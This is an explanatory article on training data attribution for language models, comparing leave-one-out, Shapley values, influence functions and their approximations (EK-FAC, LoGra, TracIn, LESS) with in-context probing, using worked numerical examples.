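# Ranking training examples by prompting and by gradients: data attribution and its agreement with influence functions

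## What it means to attribute a model's behaviour to its training examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, lists dataset curation and model interpretability among the uses of data attribution. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea to statisticians who worried that one unusual data point could distort a regression line. It reproduces an example in which most of the points lie along a rising line, but a single stray point turns the fitted line almost at right angles to it. The natural check is to delete the point, refit the line and see what changes. Much of the field still relies on this check or on ways to avoid the computation that refitting requires.

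A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Suppose a training example is "What is the capital of Australia? Canberra." and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.25 after the question. The log-likelihood of that answer is the natural logarithm of 0.25, about −1.39. If an answer has several pieces, their logarithms are added. The loss measures how badly the model does, and for language models it is usually the log-likelihood with the sign flipped. Here the loss is about 1.39, and it would fall to about 0.69 if the probability rose to 0.5.

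A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, which lowers the loss, and repeats this over many small batches of examples. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more specific dataset, starting from a model that already has general abilities.

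Prompting with an example, unlike training on it, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The user puts the Canberra question and its answer in the prompt, just above a new question such as "What is the capital of Canada?" The example has an effect only while it stays in the prompt.

Below, z stands for a training example and z' for a target example, the item on which someone measures the effect of z.

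### Attribution, valuation and selection

Three tasks have overlapping names. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. Data valuation assigns each example a value, usually its contribution to performance on a whole target set. Data selection chooses which examples to train on. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat "data attribution" and "data valuation" as synonyms, and so does *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). This is fairly reasonable because most attribution scores are additive, so summing an example's scores over all the target examples gives a number that can serve as its value.

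Duplicates complicate attribution. Suppose a training set contains the Canberra example twice and doesn't mention Canberra anywhere else, and the trained model answers the question correctly. The two copies together explain the answer. But if someone deletes one copy and retrains, the model still learns the fact from the other and answers "Canberra". Judged by deletion, each copy is therefore worth nothing on its own. Someone who can only keep a limited amount of data would take a third view, keeping one copy, no matter which, and using the remaining space for other examples.

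So a good attribution score can be a poor guide to selecting training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that a common kind of selection algorithm picks one of several equally important points and skips the others as redundant, whereas most influence estimators give similar points similar scores. Someone who takes the top of an influence ranking may therefore fill the training set with near-copies. People still select data this way because it is simple. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes a typical procedure, which scores every training example against the test samples, ranks the examples by their highest score, and trains only on the top 1,000.

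Attribution also looks back at a model that already exists, while selection chooses examples for the next round of training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the right ones to train it on next.

### The leave-one-out effect and the Shapley value

The leave-one-out effect makes the deletion check exact. Train one model on the full dataset and another on everything except z, then compare their losses on the target:

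effect of z on z' = (loss on z' without z) − (loss on z' with z)

A positive score means that z helped, but sign conventions vary between papers. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, subtract in the opposite order, so a helpful example has a negative score in their paper.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) treats training examples as the players. The utility U(S) of a subset S is the performance of a model trained on S alone, and the marginal contribution of an example z to S is U(S with z) − U(S). The Shapley value of z averages these contributions over all subsets that lack z, first within each subset size and then across sizes, so that every size has equal weight. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley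 Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives an equivalent description in which the examples arrive in a random order and each one gets credit for the improvement when it arrives. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

A small invented dataset shows how far the two measures can diverge. Let A and B be copies of one example and C a different one. A test has ten questions, and an untrained model answers none of them. Either copy alone teaches the model six answers, and having both teaches it nothing extra. C teaches two other answers. The utilities are then:

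- U(nothing) = 0
- U(A) = U(B) = U(A, B) = 6
- U(C) = 2
- U(A, C) = U(B, C) = U(A, B, C) = 8

Removing A from the full set leaves the score at 8, so its leave-one-out effect, measured here in correct answers, is 0. The same goes for B. Removing C drops the score to 6, so its effect is 2. For the Shapley value there are six orders of arrival to go through:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
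|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Leave-one-out puts C first. The Shapley value puts C last.

Both rankings are arithmetically correct, but the Shapley ranking depends on how many copies of A there are. With four copies instead of two, each would have a Shapley value of 1.5, and C would come first on both measures. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the general pattern in a simplified model where one point is enough to cover its whole group. If several interchangeable points are jointly worth some amount, leave-one-out gives each of them exactly zero, and the Shapley value splits the amount equally among them. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) has a small clustered dataset that behaves this way. Only the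 point with a cluster to itself has a non-zero leave-one-out value, and it also has the highest Shapley value, since points in larger clusters get smaller shares.

The Shapley value guarantees that the examples' shares add up to the whole score. In the invented dataset the shares sum to 8, which is the whole score, while the leave-one-out effects sum to 2. Jia and colleagues list this guarantee among the properties that single out the Shapley value, and it matters a good deal if the purpose is to split a payment. Leave-one-out's real failing is that it lacks this guarantee, but some criticism of it has gone too far. In the first version of their paper, Ghorbani and Zou wrote that it fails their conditions for fair valuation, yet it satisfies all three they listed: an example that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable examples get equal values, and values add across performance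 measures. Hammoudeh and Lowd class it with the Shapley value for that reason.

Both numbers also depend on the rest of the dataset, the learning algorithm and the performance measure, as Ghorbani and Zou stress for values in general. Deleting B from the invented dataset raises A's leave-one-out effect from 0 to 6, though A is unchanged.

### Why nobody computes them for a large language model

Few organisations can afford to train a leading language model from scratch even once. For a dataset of n examples, leave-one-out takes n + 1 training runs, one on the full dataset and one with each example removed, so a modest fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples needs 10,001 runs. An exact Shapley value can take up to 2ⁿ runs, which passes a billion at n = 30. Sampling random orders for adding the examples, rather than using every order, reduces this to roughly n² runs, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd,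 or 100 million for the same 10,000 examples.

Randomness in training makes the effect of deleting one example harder to measure. Training starts from random parameters and visits the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models, and the effect of the deletion is often smaller than that difference. The only way to reduce this noise is to average over many runs, and halving the error takes about four times as many. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows the problem on a small network and a small tabular dataset. The correlation between predicted and measured effects of single deletions was close to 0 when the noise was not averaged out. Averages over a very large number of trained models did differ slightly depending on which example was deleted, and the attribution method detected those differences.

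*LoRIF* (2026) used a leave-one-out test to measure the effect of removing individual examples from a dataset of 1,024 short training sequences. The test covered only 50 sequences, about 5% of this tiny dataset, but required 2,550 training runs: for each of 50 random seeds, one model was trained on the full dataset and 50 were trained with a sequence removed. For large language models, researchers also fall back on indirect evidence. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that current work tests attribution scores by how useful they are in downstream tasks, such as selecting good data.

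### When an order is enough

Some uses need a numerical value for each example, not just a ranking. Jia and colleagues were building a system with a large US hospital in which patients would contribute medical records and analysts would pay to train models on them. Dividing that money among the patients requires calculating each patient's share.

Many other uses need only a ranking. Someone choosing the best 1,000 examples doesn't need to know the size of the scores. Someone looking for wrong labels can inspect the ranking from the bottom up. Ghorbani and Zou did this on three datasets, and with Shapley rankings the mislabelled examples turned up early in the search. The leave-one-out ranking did reasonably well on one of the three models and about as well as random inspection on the other two. A ranking can also work for one task and fail at another. In *OpenDataVal*, a benchmark of eleven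 valuation methods by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), leave-one-out beat random scores at deciding which points to add or remove but did no better than random at finding flipped labels.

If only the order of the examples matters, a score that takes little compute is as good as one that takes a lot, provided that both rank the examples alike. There are several ways to measure how similar two rankings are, and they can give different results.

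Spearman correlation compares the positions of items in two ranked lists. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks, and there are n items with no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)). It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when they are exactly reversed, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of examples that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Some researchers instead report pairwise agreement, the share of pairs in the same order, which equals (1 + tau)/2 when there are no ties. An agreement of 70% is weaker than it may sound, with a tau of only 0.4, because unrelated rankings already agree on about half of their pairs.

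Top-k overlap is the share of the first k items in one list that also appear among the first k in the other. It ignores everything ranked below k.

Suppose the correct order of five items is P, Q, R, S, T, and two cheap methods produce these rankings:

| Ranking | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Pairwise agreement | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, R, Q, S, T | 0.9 | 0.8 | 90% | 1 of 2 |
| P, Q, T, S, R | 0.6 | 0.4 | 70% | 2 of 2 |

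The first ranking scores higher on every overall measure but gets the top two wrong, so the second is the better guide for choosing two items, even though it reverses the bottom three. In longer lists, the overall correlation can hide much larger errors at the top. If the first ten of 1,000 items are swapped as a block with the next ten, the Spearman correlation stays above 0.9999 while the top-10 overlap is zero. This affects how to read published figures such as those from the leave-one-out test in *LoRIF*, which computes a Spearman correlation for each target over 50 examples drawn uniformly at random. The test therefore checks the general order but reveals little about the few examples at the very top, which are the ones that selection uses.

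Influence functions are the usual way to avoid retraining a language model. They estimate the leave-one-out effect from gradients, but this still takes considerable computation. In-context probing is a much simpler proposed method, which places one training example in the prompt and checks whether the model then assigns the target answers a higher probability. Can this score, which takes little computation, rank training examples in the same order as the gradients do?

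## Estimating influence from gradients

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Influence functions use calculus to find how the trained model would shift if a training example's weight in the training loss changed by a tiny amount, rather than if the example were removed.

### Deriving the influence function

Write L(z, θ) for the loss on z of a model with parameters θ. Training on N examples looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss:

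J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. The best parameters then depend on ε, so call them θ*(ε). Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set the problem up in this way and solve it with a standard theorem of calculus. Written out, the steps are:

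1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0 for every small ε.
2. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The result is H × dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0. Here H is the Hessian of J, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around θ*.
3. Solve for the change in the parameters: dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).
4. By the chain rule, the loss on a target z' changes at the rate −∇L(z') · H⁻¹∇L(z), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

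Each training example starts with a weight of 1/N, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/N. The two minus signs cancel:

(loss on z' without z) − (loss on z' with z) ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(z') · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The left side is the leave-one-out effect. The factor 1/N is the same for every training example and can't affect a ranking, so it is usual to drop it:

influence of z on z' = ∇L(z') · H⁻¹∇L(z)

For every score below, a positive value means that z helps, as with the leave-one-out effect. *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (Jiao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) drops the minus sign between two equations without comment, which gives the same convention. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (Yang, Huang and Liu, 2025) keeps the minus sign, so a helpful example has a negative score in its formula. But the paper also describes discarding examples with negative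 influence, which under that formula would remove the helpful ones, so its experiments presumably use the opposite sign.

A one-parameter model is enough to check the formula. The model predicts the same number θ for every input, and its loss on a data point x is ½(x − θ)². Training on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 sets θ to their mean, 4. The gradient of the loss at x is θ − x, and the Hessian is 1. If the target is the data point 2, its gradient is 2 and the gradient of the data point 10 is −6, so the influence of 10 on the target is −12, or −2.4 after dividing by N = 5. Retraining without the 10 lowers the mean to 2.5 and the target loss from 2 to 0.125, a true effect of −1.875. The estimate has the right sign, but its magnitude is 28% too large because removing one of five points is a large change. With thousands of data points, the error would be much smaller.

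### Assumptions that language models break

The derivation assumes that θ* is a true minimum, that the Hessian there is invertible, and that the change in the parameters is small enough for a linear approximation.

Grosse and colleagues describe two ways in which modern neural networks break the conditions on the minimum. First, they have so many parameters that many different settings fit the training data equally well. The training loss is then completely flat in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. Second, developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting. Away from a minimum, the curvature can be negative in some directions, and dividing by a negative curvature reverses the sign of that direction's contribution to the score.

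The usual fix is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, and add damping. G treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters, which guarantees that no curvature is negative. Damping then adds a positive constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so that none is zero. The score becomes ∇L(z') · (G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z), where I is the identity matrix.

This score estimates how the model would change if its developers put a little more weight on z while keeping its parameters, and its outputs on the training data, close to their current values. This is slightly different from the original question. Grosse and colleagues test their estimates against this quantity, called the proximal Bregman response function, rather than against retraining, so their tests don't measure how accurately the estimates predict the effects of retraining.

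### How curvature can reverse a ranking

Suppose a model has two parameters and the target's gradient is (1, 2). The Hessian is diag(4, 0.5), so the training loss has a steep curvature of 4 along the first parameter and a gentle curvature of 0.5 along the second. The inverse Hessian is diag(0.25, 2). Training example A has the gradient (3, 0) and B has (0, 1).

| Example | Gradient | Inner product with the target | Influence |
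|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |

Including the Hessian changes the top-ranked example from A to B. A has the larger gradient, but it acts on a parameter to which the loss on the other training data is highly sensitive. Extra weight on A therefore moves that parameter only a little before the rising loss on the other data cancels the gain. B acts on a parameter that barely affects the loss on the other data, so the same extra weight moves it much further.

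Increasing the damping λ reduces the effect of differences in curvature, so the ranking moves back towards the one the plain inner product gives. With damping, A scores 3/(4 + λ) and B scores 2/(0.5 + λ). The scores are equal at λ = 6.5, and above that A ranks first again. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer of the network. In this example that would be 0.225, which leaves B well ahead.

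### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A model with n parameters has a Hessian with n² entries. For 8 billion parameters, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, or about 128 million terabytes at two bytes each, which is too large to store. Inverting the matrix is even less feasible, because the time required grows with n³.

Computing the score requires only the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient, not the whole inverse. A typical user has a few targets and many training examples, so it is more efficient to compute H⁻¹∇L(z') once for each target and then take its dot product with every training gradient. Grosse and colleagues count this as one of the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining.

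An older algorithm, LiSSA, finds the vector by adding up a series. To divide by a curvature of 0.5, for example, it adds 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2. Each term takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and directions with low curvature need many terms. For a curvature of 0.01, it takes about 460 terms to get within 1% of the answer. In practice, LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, and it has to start again for each target.

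Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which does most of its computation once per model. It builds on an earlier approximation, K-FAC, which makes two simplifications. K-FAC ignores curvature that involves parameters in two different layers, so it can handle each layer separately. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights for a single token (a word or piece of a word) is the product of two much shorter vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. K-FAC also assumes that these two vectors vary independently, which splits the layer's curvature matrix into two small ones. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 16 trillion entries. The two small matrices have 17 million between them, and K-FAC can invert each one separately.

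EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds, but it measures the curvature along each one from sampled gradients instead of inferring it from the independence assumption. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured curvature.

With this method, Grosse and colleagues computed influences for models of 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had applied influence functions to models of at most 300 million parameters. EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response function about as well as LiSSA did, and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several targets. The plain inner product matched it less well. Grosse and colleagues covered only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and left out the attention layers.

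Even with fast inversion, estimating influence requires computing the gradient of every candidate training example. For a whole pretraining dataset, this costs as much as pretraining itself, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars. They tried two ways around this. One was to use a keyword-matching formula to pick the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the target, and to compute gradients only for those. This is quick, but it excludes influential sequences with a similar meaning but different words.

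Their other method was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many targets before discarding it. Memory limits this method, because a computer can hold only a few full-size gradients at a time. They found that they could compress the target vectors heavily with negligible error, which let them hold hundreds at once. They then scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, but this was only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they probably missed some sequences more influential than any they found.

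### Storing compressed gradients

Computing the training gradients once and storing them would be better, but each training example has its own gradient, which takes up 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number.

Random projection multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix to produce a much shorter vector. On average, this preserves the inner products between gradients. The Hessian also becomes small enough to invert directly. But a matrix that reduces a gradient from 8 billion numbers to about 4,000 would take up 128 terabytes.

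Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) solved this in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* with a method called LoGra, which relies on the same structure as K-FAC. LoGra uses two small random matrices to shrink a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, then multiplies the resulting short vectors together. This gives a valid projection of the full gradient without having to build the full gradient itself. For the same 8-billion-parameter model, the random matrices take up about 1 gigabyte.

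Choe and colleagues also argue that discarding most of the gradient might do little harm. In the damped influence formula, each direction's contribution includes a factor of c/(c + λ), where c is the direction's curvature. This factor is near 1 when the curvature is well above λ and near 0 when it is well below, so damping already suppresses the directions with the lowest curvature. Projection drops some directions entirely, so the argument supports a projection designed to keep the high-curvature directions better than it supports a random one. When they tested both, the designed projection did better on two image benchmarks but relatively poorly on a language model, probably because they had adapted it from a simpler kind of network. They used random matrices for their large language models.

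They compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, and a billion tokens of web text, using a single A100 GPU:

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Training–target pairs scored per second, 4 targets at a time | 12.2 | 1,600 |
| Training–target pairs scored per second, 256 targets at a time | not possible | 79,000 |
| Disk space | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |

The 6,500-fold improvement that Choe and colleagues highlight compares LoGra with 256 targets at a time to EK-FAC with four. With four targets each, the improvement is about 130-fold. Neither figure includes the time LoGra needs to compute and store the gradients, which is about 59 hours for a billion tokens at the fastest rate they measured, 4,696 tokens a second. They estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours to score the whole dataset against 256 targets, or about $45,000 at the $4 an hour they quote for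 an A100. LoGra would need about 61 hours in all, or less than $250. Each further batch of 256 targets would take under two hours, since the gradients are already stored. In small tests that involved retraining, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

### One gradient step instead of an optimum

The simplest response to the Hessian is to leave it out. The gradient inner-product score is:

inner-product score of z for z' = ∇L(z') · ∇L(z)

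It amounts to replacing H with the identity matrix, as if the training loss curved equally in every direction. The two-parameter example shows that this can change the ranking, although Jiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the ranking stayed mostly the same. The score can also be justified without using the optimum or the Hessian of the training loss.

Take a model with parameters θ and train it on z for a single step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η. The new parameters are θ − η∇L(z). The one-step training score is the resulting change in the log-likelihood of the target's answer:

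one-step score = (log-likelihood of the answer after the step) − (log-likelihood before it)

The loss is the log-likelihood with its sign flipped, so this equals the target loss before the step minus the target loss after it. A Taylor expansion writes the loss at the new parameters in terms of its derivatives at the old ones:

L(z', θ − η∇L(z)) = L(z', θ) − η ∇L(z') · ∇L(z) + ½η² ∇L(z) · H'∇L(z) + …

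H' is the Hessian of the target loss alone, not of the average training loss. Subtracting both sides from L(z', θ) gives:

one-step score = η ∇L(z') · ∇L(z) − ½η² ∇L(z) · H'∇L(z) + …

If the learning rate η is small, the terms with η² and higher powers are negligible, which leaves η times the gradient inner product. Because η is the same for every training example, the two scores rank the examples in the same order for a given target.

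The approximation becomes inaccurate when the step is too large for the curvature. If the target loss in the earlier example is exactly quadratic, with the same curvatures of 4 and 0.5, the one-step score is 3η − 18η² for A and 2η − 0.25η² for B.

| Learning rate | A, approximate | A, exact | B, approximate | B, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.028 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.198 |
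| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.12 | 0.4 | 0.39 |

At a learning rate of 0.01 the approximation is good. At 0.1 the order of the two examples reverses, because the step on A overshoots along the steep parameter. At 0.2 training on A makes performance on the target worse, although the inner product still ranks A as more helpful. Jiao and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.00002, which looks very safe, but the error also depends on the gradient's length and the curvature, and both can be far larger in a language model than in this example. The approximation is least reliable for examples whose gradients are nearly at right angles to the target's, because the inner product is then close to zero and even a small second-order term can decide the sign of the one-step score.

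The match can also fail when scores are combined across many targets. Jiao and colleagues score an example by the share of targets whose answers become more likely after the step. Suppose a step raises the log-likelihood of nine answers by 0.01 each and lowers that of one other answer by 0.5. The example scores 90%, although the average change is −0.041. An average of inner products would rank this example near the bottom, so the two scores would disagree even if the Taylor approximation were perfect for each target.

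The one-step score also takes more computation than the inner product when there are many targets. For Jiao and colleagues' set of about 52,000 instruction examples and 100 targets, the one-step score needs about 52,000 separate training steps, each from the same starting model, and about 5.2 million evaluations of targets on the updated models. The inner product needs about 52,100 gradients, one for each example and one for each target, which are then multiplied together in pairs.

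### TracIn, LESS and the Adam optimiser

TracIn (Pruthi et al., 2020) extends the one-step argument to a whole training run. Each time training uses z, the loss on the target falls by roughly the learning rate times the inner product of their gradients at that step, so the sum of these amounts estimates z's contribution. Recording every step would be impractical, so TracIn adds up inner products at a few saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints. The estimate reflects the path that training actually took and doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum. But the developers must have kept the checkpoints, and each one used requires another pass over the training data.

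The Taylor proof assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and moves the parameter by the first divided by the square root of the second. A parameter whose gradients are usually large therefore takes smaller steps relative to its gradient, and the update can point in quite a different direction from the gradient.

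This alone can reverse the order of A and B. On Adam's first step, the gradient's size cancels out in the ratio of the two averages, so each parameter with a non-zero gradient moves by the full learning rate. The update for A is then proportional to (1, 0) instead of (3, 0), and the update for B to (0, 1). Their inner products with the target gradient, (1, 2), are 1 and 2, so B ranks above A. This reversal does not involve a Hessian, and it occurs however small the learning rate is.

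Xia and colleagues introduced LESS in 2024 to choose data for instruction tuning. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as TracIn with two changes. LESS replaces the raw training gradient with the update that Adam would make, and the inner product with cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors. The Adam update depends on the optimiser's running averages at that point in training, so developers have to save those averages along with the model.

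Cosine similarity prevents examples from ranking highly only because their gradients are long. Choe and colleagues found that ordinary influence functions often put outliers with very long gradients at the top of the ranking, and they too used a normalised score for their language models. For A and B, the cosine similarities are 0.45 and 0.89. Because cosine similarity measures only direction, two examples whose updates point the same way get the same score, even if one would change the model a great deal and the other hardly at all. The score is therefore no longer an estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

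### What gradient methods cost in 2026

*dattri-LLM* is a software library that runs several of these methods on large models. Liu and colleagues measured its speed on the Qwen family of models with four H200 GPUs, using training sequences of 512 tokens and gradients compressed much as in LoGra. The figures are training sequences processed per second:

| Model size (parameters) | Inner product | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
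|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 613 | 375 | 337 |
| 3 billion | 186 | 120 | 116 |
| 14 billion | 49.9 | 40.3 | 38.6 |
| 72 billion | 8.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 110 billion | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

Each test covered only 512 sequences and between one and four targets. At the speed in the bottom row, a million sequences would take about two days with EK-FAC. The inner product is almost twice as fast as EK-FAC on the smallest model but only about 20% faster on the largest, because running the model and computing the gradients take up most of the time. Once the gradients are compressed, saving computation is a weak reason to leave out the Hessian.

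Without compression, using curvature still takes a lot of computation. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues needed 3,444 seconds to score 512 short sequences against 64 targets with full-size EK-FAC. The compressed version took 126 seconds but was less accurate. They also ran a method that follows an example's effect through the later AdamW updates. At full size, it did not fit in a GPU's 183 gigabytes of memory, even for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it ran once they reduced each gradient to a random sample of its entries.

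*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses SimpleLoRIF, a method designed for speed, to find examples in a fine-tuning dataset that weaken a model's safety training. SimpleLoRIF starts from the compressed gradients of *LoRIF*, drops the curvature correction and computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. It processed all 939,343 examples in the dataset in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

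They argue that they can leave out curvature because they only need to rank the examples, but curvature can change the order, as it did for A and B. Their experiments are better support. After they removed the 20% of examples whose gradients aligned most closely with unsafe responses, models trained on the rest were harder to manipulate into unsafe answers. The ranking is therefore useful for their purpose, but this doesn't establish that it matches the one an influence function would give. Their test of how many blocks to include was also fairly weak. They checked how well the scores predicted which maths problems a model would newly solve after training. With four blocks, a newly solved problem outscored an unsolved one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

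Yang and colleagues simplified the calculation further so that they could score examples during training. For a single token, the inner product of two gradients in one layer equals the similarity of the layer's inputs multiplied by the similarity of the gradients at its outputs. Their method compares the inputs at every layer but takes the output gradients from the last layer only, so it doesn't need to send gradients back through the whole network. On a 125-million-parameter model, its scores for batches of 16 examples had an average correlation of 0.96 with estimated Shapley values, compared with 0.90 for the version that uses the gradients of every layer. But when they used it to filter a pretraining run of 10,000 batches, it discarded only 135 examples and left the model's performance practically unchanged.

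All of these methods need access to the model's parameters or internal calculations, so someone who can reach a model only through a company's online service can't use them.

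## Ranking training examples by prompting

The in-context probing score is computed only from the probabilities that the model gives to known answers, without gradients. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) introduced it as the "golden score" in *One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models*. It is part of Nuggets, their method for choosing instruction-tuning data. This data consists of pairs of instructions and responses that teach a model to do what users ask.

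They first considered a more direct test, fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on each example and measuring whether that copy did better on a range of tasks. This would require one fine-tuned model per example, and they expected that training on a single example might give unstable updates. They instead compute a score that predicts the effect of training on an example by putting it in the prompt, which requires no training. Their hypothesis is that having the example in the prompt changes the model's predictions much as training on it would.

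### The algorithm

Suppose there are N training examples to rank and m target examples, each with a question and a known answer.

1. For each target, give the model the question alone and record the log-likelihood of every token of the known answer. The average over the tokens is the zero-shot score.
2. Put one training example, both its question and its answer, in front of the target question and score the same answer again. This is the one-shot score.
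3. Do this for all m targets and count how many have a higher one-shot score than zero-shot score. The share of targets that improve is the training example's in-context probing score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other training example, then sort the examples by score.

Write x' for the target question and w₁ to w_L for the L tokens of its answer. In symbols:

zero-shot score of z' = (1/L) × [log p(w₁ | x') + log p(w₂ | x', w₁) + … + log p(w_L | x', w₁, …, w_{L−1})]

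one-shot score of z' given z = (1/L) × [log p(w₁ | z, x') + log p(w₂ | z, x', w₁) + … + log p(w_L | z, x', w₁, …, w_{L−1})]

probing score of z = (number of targets with one-shot score > zero-shot score) / m

An example gets credit for a target if it raises the probability of the target's answer, and the model doesn't generate an answer of its own. For the target "What is the capital of Canada? Ottawa.", an example that raises the probability of "Ottawa" from 0.1 to 0.2 gets credit, even if the model still gives "Toronto" a higher probability.

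Jiao and colleagues use the log-likelihood of the whole answer without dividing by L. This doesn't change the probing score, because both scores for a target have the same L and dividing by it can't change which is higher. It does matter to anyone who averages the gains instead of counting them.

### Counting and averaging can give opposite orders

Take four targets and two training examples, z₁ and z₂:

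| In the prompt | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Share improved | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.0 | −1.5 | −3.0 | −0.8 | | |
| z₁ | −1.9 | −1.4 | −2.9 | −0.9 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| z₂ | −1.0 | −1.6 | −3.1 | −0.7 | 0.50 | 0.225 |

Counting the targets that improve ranks z₁ first, while averaging the gains ranks z₂ first. Almost all of z₂'s mean gain comes from target 1, where the typical probability per token rises by a factor of 2.7. z₁ improves three targets, but only by about 10% each.

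Counting prevents any single target from determining the ranking, which is useful if the targets represent many different tasks. But it ignores the size of each change, so it can disagree with an average of gradient inner products, as the one-step score can.

Averaging subtracts the same zero-shot amount from every training example's score, so the one-shot scores alone would give the same ranking. The zero-shot scores can change the ranking by count, however, because a one-shot score is counted only if it exceeds the zero-shot score.

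Answer length can also reverse the ranking by average gain. Suppose the answer to target 1 has 5 tokens and the other three have 50 each. Without the division by L, the gains from z₁ are 0.5, 5, 5 and −5, with a mean of 1.375, and those from z₂ are 5, −5, −5 and 5, with a mean of zero, so averaging now also puts z₁ first. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) averages whole-answer gains. Because raw gains vary in scale with topic, format and response length, it then compares each example's average with those of the examples most similar to it and expresses the difference in standard deviations.

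### Choosing the targets

Li and colleagues worked mainly with Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with responses written by an OpenAI model. For their main experiments, they drew 1,000 targets from it at random. They also tried 100 random targets, and 100 chosen for variety with K-Means, which sorts items into a fixed number of groups around central points. They took the centre of each of 100 groups as a target, presumably meaning the real example closest to the centre. They preferred the K-Means set to the 1,000 random targets, based on how well models performed after fine-tuning on the examples it selected. Jiao and colleagues reused the K-Means set to select fine-tuning data.

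The two ways of choosing targets define somewhat different scores. In a random sample, a type of instruction that makes up 30% of the dataset also makes up about 30% of the targets. In the clustered set, each cluster supplies exactly one target regardless of its size, so clustering benefits an example that helps with a few rare types of task more than one that helps with a single common type.

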